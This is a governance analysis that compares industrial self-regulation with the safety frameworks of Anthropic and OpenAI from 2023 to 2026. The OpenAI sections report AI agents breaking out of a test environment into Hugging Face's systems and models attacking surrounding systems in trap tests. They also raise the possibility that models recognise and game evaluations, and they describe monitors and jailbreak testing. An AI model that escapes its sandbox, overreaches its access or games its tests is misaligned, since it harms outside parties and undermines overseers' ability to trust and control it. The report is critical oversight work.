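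Critics had asked for certification, but it had little measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after certification was introduced, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a small improvement.

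The auditors certified management practices, so a company could pass with the right procedures and still pollute as much as before. Companies may already have been following the programme's accident-prevention practices, because explosions cost them money too.

Studies of pollution by Responsible Care's members suggest that the pledge did very little to reduce it. Yet its text became stricter over time, and more than 150 companies took part in 2023, according to 3E. Someone who read only its documents would count it among the pledges that companies kept and strengthened.

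### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A commission appointed by President Carter recommended stricter government regulation and also called on the industry to set and police its own standards. Plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes INPO as a private regulatory bureaucracy that the operators pay for. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the US Navy's nuclear programme, which had an excellent safety record.

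The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect nuclear plants and rates the plants. It does not publish the ratings, but the chief executives of the operating companies have to attend a meeting about them, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive whose plant does badly has to face the others. A poor rating can also raise the operator's insurance premiums.

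INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator only twice in about twenty years, but every operator knew that it could happen. Both times the regulator then made its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

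The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* refers to nuclear operators' shared fate, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill made the same point when it considered whether oil companies could copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission saw important similarities, such as both industries' dependence on government permission to operate. It also saw obstacles, including that nuclear companies could watch one another much more easily because only 26 of them owned all the American plants.

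American nuclear plants have become much safer since the 1980s. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* puts both workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents at about a seventh of what they were then. These are INPO's own figures, and they do not measure how much of the improvement it caused. All American operators belong to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. The regulator also became stricter after 1979, and the operators gained experience. There is therefore much better evidence that INPO lasted than that it worked, although Rees, who studied it closely, judged it a success.

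The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has lasted. It contributed a section to *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account of American nuclear safety, published in May 2026, 47 years after the Three Mile Island accident.

Public attention to nuclear power never faded as completely as attention to most emissions targets did. The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 revived it, and people are unusually afraid of radioactivity. Blandford and May (2012) write in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that this fear, and the well-informed groups that acted on it, pushed the industry in the United States and some other countries to learn from experience.

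They also found that, after accidents around the world, nuclear operators more often adopted lessons that also made their plants run more efficiently, such as better standard procedures, than ones that cost money immediately and guarded against an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defences. Downs would have expected this, and it happened even in an industry with powerful regulators.

### Why INPO did better than Responsible Care

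Responsible Care and INPO both followed a famous accident, in industries where one company's failure damaged the reputation of all the others. Both also relied on embarrassing executives in front of their peers. Responsible Care still did not speed up its members' progress on pollution, so these features cannot be enough to make a voluntary program work.

A shared reputation also tempts companies to free-ride. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A single company can then save money by doing less than it promised and leaving the others to protect the industry's name. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* describes the classic remedy, which is to force the minority of free riders to comply so that the majority have a reason to continue.

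King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list three ways self-regulation in the nuclear industry differed from that in the chemical industry: fewer companies took part, government regulation reduced competition between them, and a regulator could punish those that cheated. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who know what a company is doing and do not depend on it. Trade associations have difficulty imposing such penalties themselves, partly because competition law limits how far rival companies can agree to punish each other.

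The later history of Responsible Care only partly supports this. From 2005, outside auditors checked its members, but nothing measurable changed. However, the auditors looked at procedures, and a company that failed its audit risked its place in a trade association, while a nuclear operator risked having its plant closed. Independent checks probably help most when they measure the danger itself and when failing them has serious consequences.

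Andrew King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes have a forum where members can discuss and revise the rules, in addition to outside pressure and impartial checks. A company in such a forum has to persuade others before the rules change, whereas an AI company can revise its own framework without doing so.

This evidence comes from very few cases. INPO differed from Responsible Care in several ways at once, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Blandford and May also warn that a strong, independent regulator is necessary for nuclear safety but not sufficient.

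### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

In some respects, the leading AI companies resemble nuclear operators more than chemical firms. There are few of them, and a catastrophe at one would probably lead to regulation of them all.

But American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and could share safety advice without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same users, researchers and investors. When they made their main promises, no licensing agency could shut down a dangerous model. On both points they were closer to the chemical companies, or worse off.

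The danger from AI models is also harder to measure than chemical releases. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises because the law required every plant to report its releases in pounds. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Dangerous abilities in AI models have no agreed unit, and the companies have designed many of the tests themselves. As models improve, a promise that was easy to keep in 2023 may also become hard to keep even if its wording stays the same, whereas a chemical plant's promise to prevent leaks does not become more demanding in this way.

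The 61 percent success rate for emissions targets is a poor forecast for AI promises, because the companies that set those targets were larger and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, and because making a modest cut over several years is a different task from holding back a profitable product. The study's method is more useful than its result. Outsiders can apply it to AI promises that have a date or a number, such as the Seoul signatories' promise to publish a framework before the summit in France, but not to a commitment to pause, which has no deadline.

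## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The fourth revision, on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to hold a model back until its safeguards were ready. Since then Anthropic has mainly promised to report on risks and to work towards published goals. It has kept most of these promises so far, but they are much less demanding than a pause would be.

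### Fewer numbers in version 2.0

Version 1.0 set many numerical requirements, and some proved hard to meet. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found other shortfalls besides the late and incomplete tests. In one area, it had not designed its tests to give the promised sixfold margin of warning. It had also changed its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update.

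Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and removed most of these numbers. Anthropic would now run a full round of tests after effective compute grew fourfold or after six months of improvements made since a model's initial training. The old limit was three months, which Anthropic said had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. Informal estimates replaced the sixfold margin because nobody knew how to calculate a precise one. Anthropic also dropped a rule about using 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and its testers would instead try about as hard as a real attacker.

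Version 1.0 required the board to approve specific tests in advance. Anthropic replaced this requirement in version 2.0, saying its best tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. It instead had to argue, from all the evidence it had, that a model was still well short of each threshold.

These reasons are believable, and several came from failures that Anthropic had admitted in public. But unlike a number, a company's claim to have tried as hard as an attacker would is difficult for outsiders to check. Version 2.0 made up for some of this with new written reports on capabilities and safeguards, internal critique, and advice from outside experts. It also kept the pause commitment, under which Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

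Anthropic made one threshold less strict in October 2024. Under the 2023 policy, early signs that a model could replicate itself would have triggered the level 3 safeguards. After the change, they triggered only further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the degree of self-replication ability it first considered did not need those safeguards.

Version 2.1 followed on 31 March 2025 and added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also dropped the promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. The company argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise had the advantage of requiring Anthropic to define the next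 threshold before any of its models came close to it.

### A wider exception for rivals

Version 2.0 replaced the 2023 exception for extreme emergencies with a much broader clause about competitors. Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

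An ordinary commercial competitor could now trigger the exception. This was arguably the most important change to the pause commitment before 2026, but Anthropic did not mention it in its change-log entries for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2.

### Insiders and the level 3 security standard

The level 3 security standard protects model weights from theft. At first, the only insider threat it excluded was from highly sophisticated employees compromised by a foreign state. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded threats from all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and made it in a footnote. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated the level 3 safeguards for the first time.

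Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that the standard covered. The first was that a model could help amateurs make weapons. Anthropic argued that this becomes a large-scale danger when many people can use a model without its filters, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the filters) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The second was that a model doing AI research might sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

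The argument about weapons is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in October 2024, when Anthropic last revised the list of attackers that the standard had to stop. Perhaps the security team only noticed the problem while preparing to meet the standard, or perhaps the company could not have met the old requirement in time. The published record fits both explanations. To its credit, Anthropic activated the safeguards without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

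### The rewrite of February 2026

Through version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

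Strong protection against theft by states ended up on the second list. RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of model weights on a five-level scale. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 even their top-priority ones. Version 3.0 recommends security roughly in line with level 4 for any company whose models could automate AI research or help experts create new biological weapons. Anthropic's own plan for automated research includes thorough logging of its internal AI work, assessments of its models' behaviour, better testing of its filters, and research projects on extreme security.

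Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then do at least as well as they do.

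Neither promise covers a close race in which one company is careless, the situation that worries people most. They also don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Both promises apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence, and it admits that it will often lack the information. Under the 2023 policy the company would pause unless there was an emergency elsewhere, but since February 2026 it has been free to continue unless it has good evidence about its competitors.

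Anthropic may now also excuse its own model's risk by pointing to other companies' models, which it refused to do in 2023. If it does so, it must publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

Some of the rewrite strengthened the policy. Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each report would give an overall judgement of the risk and of whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with dates, and promised not to weaken its existing protections against misuse for weapons.

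### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument was that pausing is a collective action problem, because a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful ones. In the same passage, Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic also gave three practical reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available before such studies finished. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

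The first reason explains why Anthropic had trouble persuading other companies and governments to act. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the old policy already had a good way to handle ambiguity, which was to apply the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did this in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost.

The third reason is better, but the company illustrated it with RAND's security level 5, which RAND considers currently impossible. The company's own recommendations ask for roughly level 4, which a company might be able to reach alone even if it can't reach level 5.

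Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that doing so would have betrayed the policy's purpose. This is a fair point, because a company misleads the public more by making a promise meaningless while keeping its wording than by openly dropping it.

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed an escape clause for such commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper and later joined Anthropic, defended the rewrite partly by arguing that the policy had always contained a warning about rivals. That describes the versions from October 2024 onwards much better than the first. Even so, Anthropic did not use the competitor clause in February 2026. Using it would have required a particular competitor to be at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, while rewriting the policy required only a forecast that something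 like this would happen.

Critics complained that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees the new policy as built on flexibility, with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. His assessment is close to right for releases but undervalues the reporting duties, which go well beyond what Anthropic published before.

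*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British research organisation GovAI, is more mixed. It credits frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It also states that the earlier versions of the policy contained a commitment to pause.

Anthropic followed its own procedure when it rewrote the policy, so the rewrite was not a breach. The new version replaced the pause commitment with a much weaker conditional one.

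### Four revisions in three months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1, on 2 April, redefined the threshold for automated research and stated that the company remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

Version 3.2, released on 29 April, clearly strengthened the policy. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about the choice of reviewers.

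Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, an expert-backed team with moderate resources to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model meets it if it could replace one of the world's leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, for a well-funded team working on such a weapon from design to use. The weapon now has to be at least about as destructive as COVID-19. The change lowered the amount of harm required but probably raised the ability required, so it is hard to say whether the threshold became stricter overall.

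Until Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the complete Risk Reports. Anthropic now shares them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. But Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer people can now do that. Version 3.4 also requires the company to disclose every redaction in the public version.

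### Risk Reports and the Roadmap so far

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 in February and the second on 14 August 2026, just inside the six-month limit. The second is long and often candid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its own limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. As a result, it raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its rating for misaligned models in important settings from "very low" to "low". Strong classifiers are central to the protections Anthropic promised to maintain, so the gap looks like a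 lapse in practice, although the reporting duty did make it public.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, but Anthropic invited METR to review parts of both reports anyway. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report after the review.

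The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power when Mowshowitz discussed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He found it odd that the main threats in the report did not include cyberattacks, which OpenAI's framework has covered since 2023.

The Roadmap's goals are explicitly not binding, but they have dates, so outsiders can check them much as they would check emissions targets. The table draws on the archive of former goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

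| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Finish the first phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic declared the goal met on 8 July |
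| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired on 19 October |
| Build attack testing that beats outside participants | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these is the most impressive. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways past its biological weapons filters. It compared their best attempts with those of an automated system on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

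The goal about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, went less well. Anthropic kept the document public and up to date and used it in its assessments, but tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline and said it would think about which alignment goals work best. In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it can't achieve it. It gave a different reason for retiring this goal, but the Roadmap now has no dated alignment goal.

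These are Anthropic's own judgements of its progress, and it redacts parts of the Roadmap. On this evidence, it has met most of its goals, some of them late or only in part, and has published its reasons whenever it changed a goal.

### When models speed up AI research

The policy's changes are clearest in its threshold for automated AI research, because Anthropic's models have come close to it. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, dangerous abilities could develop faster than anyone can test for them.

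| Version | The threshold | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None for AI research; the nearest was early signs of self-replication | Have level 3 safeguards ready or pause |
| 2.0 | A model can significantly advance AI development | Show that the model is well short of this, or have stronger safeguards in place |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | Lower: a model can do an entry-level researcher's job. Upper: it can dramatically speed up progress | Lower: level 3 security and a written case about misalignment. Upper: at least level 4 security |
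| 3.0 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Report on the risk and pursue the planned safeguards; delay only in the two situations involving competitors |
| 3.4 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | The same as in version 3.0 |

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic explained why it had written its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 before the lower threshold required one. It said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the report.

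Anthropic carried out the main duty attached to the lower threshold early, so it was not trying to escape the duties at that level. Version 3.0 keeps much of that duty by requiring every Risk Report to discuss whether models might commit sabotage. The upper threshold had the expensive requirement, security strong enough to stop theft by states, although Anthropic had never worked out the level 4 standard in detail. Version 3.0 removed that requirement when Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold.

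The definition then changed twice more. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that the rate of progress in AI abilities had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

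Version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold should capture progress that feeds on itself. The reasoning is coherent, but the company could now depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the threshold.

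The August Risk Report rated the danger from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

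Anthropic then changed its position within days. On 2 November it told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it might imminently meet the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. The next day it filed another version, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, saying it had now determined that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

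Under version 2.2, a model that could speed up progress this dramatically would have required at least level 4 security before Anthropic could continue training or deploying it. The company might still have argued that no existing model had reached that threshold, or used the competitor clause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safeguards. OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength.

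The determination does test some of the newer promises. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and Anthropic must obtain an outside review if that report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. It is unclear whether a determination about expected models triggers this duty. The Roadmap had suggested that Anthropic might meet the threshold as soon as early 2027, and that most of the current goals would be complete by then. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it had not finished its projects to log all critical AI development and to automate investigations of attacks, which were due by 1 January 2027.

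That same month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy now leaves that decision mostly to the company's judgement at the time, and the company warned investors in the filing of 2 November that it might rewrite the policy again.

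## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, sixteen months after the beta. The company loosened several promises but kept a rule that it would halt development of a sufficiently dangerous model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Anthropic gave up a similar rule ten months later. OpenAI's rule first mattered in August 2026, when the company slowed work on a model called Astra. It released Astra in September, after deciding that its new safeguards were good enough.

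### From four grades to two

Under the beta framework, OpenAI graded each model twice in every risk area, first without safeguards and then with them. It ran the same tests both times and could release the model only if every second grade was medium or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do without safeguards. The company said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they had no practical role in its work. OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

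OpenAI had a good reason for this change. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score low on a test made up of them, but the score doesn't show what happens when a determined user gets past the refusals. OpenAI called its old method flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately. Its staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each possible harm, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders still make the decision.

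The 2025 version uses a better method but gives outsiders less to hold OpenAI to. The beta defined a medium grade for each risk area, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimised under the 2025 version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, approves of the kinds of misuse safeguards OpenAI listed but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the beta but warned that it relied on the company to honour its spirit, and the 2025 version relies on that even more.

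### Thresholds that moved both ways

OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which made the policy stricter. In the 2023 version, a model reached the threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Since April 2025 it has been enough to do so in many well-protected critical systems. In both versions, a model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The 2025 commentary still described this threshold as extremely high, but Astra reached it within seventeen months.

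OpenAI mostly loosened its thresholds for weapons. Under the beta framework, a model was Critical if it could help anyone create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and High if it could help an expert develop a new one. OpenAI removed both conditions. It also stopped setting thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, on the grounds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It became stricter in one respect. It now compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, so it can't argue that a new model adds little to what last year's chatbots could already do.

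OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for automated AI research. In the beta, a model was Critical if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed. Under the 2025 version, a model must either be a superhuman researcher or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator. If OpenAI relied on that condition alone, it would halt development only after several months at that pace.

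### Fewer promised tests and audits

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubled. It now promises to test them before each major release, and earlier only if its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous during development. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up.

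The beta also promised independent audits of the test results and at least one safety drill a year. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI arranges outside tests if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. OpenAI openly gave the drills a lower priority, arguing that constant attack testing would be more durable. Under the beta, a Preparedness team reported monthly to OpenAI's leaders and board. The 2025 version mentions neither the team nor the monthly reports. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

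### Models that never leave the company

The treatment of internal use improved after the beta. In the beta, "deployment" meant release outside the company, so a High model used only by OpenAI's staff needed protection against theft but no safeguards against what it might do by itself.

The 2025 version covers important agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) even if OpenAI uses them only internally. Before the company uses a model with High cyber abilities internally on a large scale, it must have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Possible safeguards include a second AI system that watches the agent, human approval of its actions, and logs that nobody can edit. OpenAI warned that a model able to get around its isolated test environment or its monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk, and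 fifteen months later OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment.

### Persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025. It argued that many of the dangers need a society-wide response and do not meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would deal with them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

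Mowshowitz rejects this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agrees that society has a role but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. At the beta's Critical level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and he thinks society could not cope with that even if it had prepared. He also argues that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

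His reply is convincing for the Critical level, which OpenAI described in 2023 as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI's argument works better for the lower levels, where the beta compared models to a newspaper op-ed. Parts of the persuasion category also survived. The beta had included tests for deception and social engineering in that category, and the 2025 version lists both among its "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not give thresholds of their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation.

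### The competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer has produced a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

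These conditions are stricter than the ones Anthropic set in October 2024, which let it lower its safeguards when a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI has to wait until the rival has passed it. But if the rival has no safeguards, almost any that OpenAI keeps will be more protective. The condition about overall risk may not restrain OpenAI much either, because once one dangerous model is widely available, a second may add little risk. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The clause would slow such a race but could not stop it, because each company could lower its safeguards to just above those of a less protective rival.

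A less conspicuous provision may matter more than the competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. That clause's conditions do not apply to this judgement. OpenAI could therefore let a rival's carelessness influence an ordinary release without declaring that it had lowered its safeguards, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

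OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in its August and September 2026 statements about Astra. It increased its safeguards in those weeks, though nothing in the statements suggests that its rivals had slowed down.

### The break-in and the pause

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. In November, California sued OpenAI over the incident.

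OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The lack of monitoring may not have violated the Framework, which required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber capability, because OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. If so, the Framework did not require those safeguards during tests, where the company deliberately gave its models dangerous tasks with fewer safeguards than usual.

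A second problem followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration. According to Axios, this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

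OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the fullest account. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other Astra workloads could not resume until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

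OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which is an overstatement because the percentage does not apply to all of the company's computing. It is still a large, recurring commitment of computing power for a company that is short of it, and OpenAI took it on although no law set such a figure.

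It is less clear how much of the pause was due to the Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to make its infrastructure more secure. Neither statement gave the dates of the pause. If the two weeks began before 7 August, OpenAI paused because of an accident, and the capability threshold only gave it a reason to continue slowly.

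### What a Critical model required

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In another test, it found two unknown flaws that the testers had not planted.

In the same statement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, 25 days after it first raised the alarm. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests with cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had further filters to back up these refusals. It also set traps to test whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. These results are encouraging,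 but a model that recognised the traps would also have passed.

The table compares what OpenAI had promised for a model at this level with what it did.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Have safeguards in place by the time a model becomes Critical | Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to become Critical | OpenAI was still adding safeguards when it could no longer rule out the Critical level |
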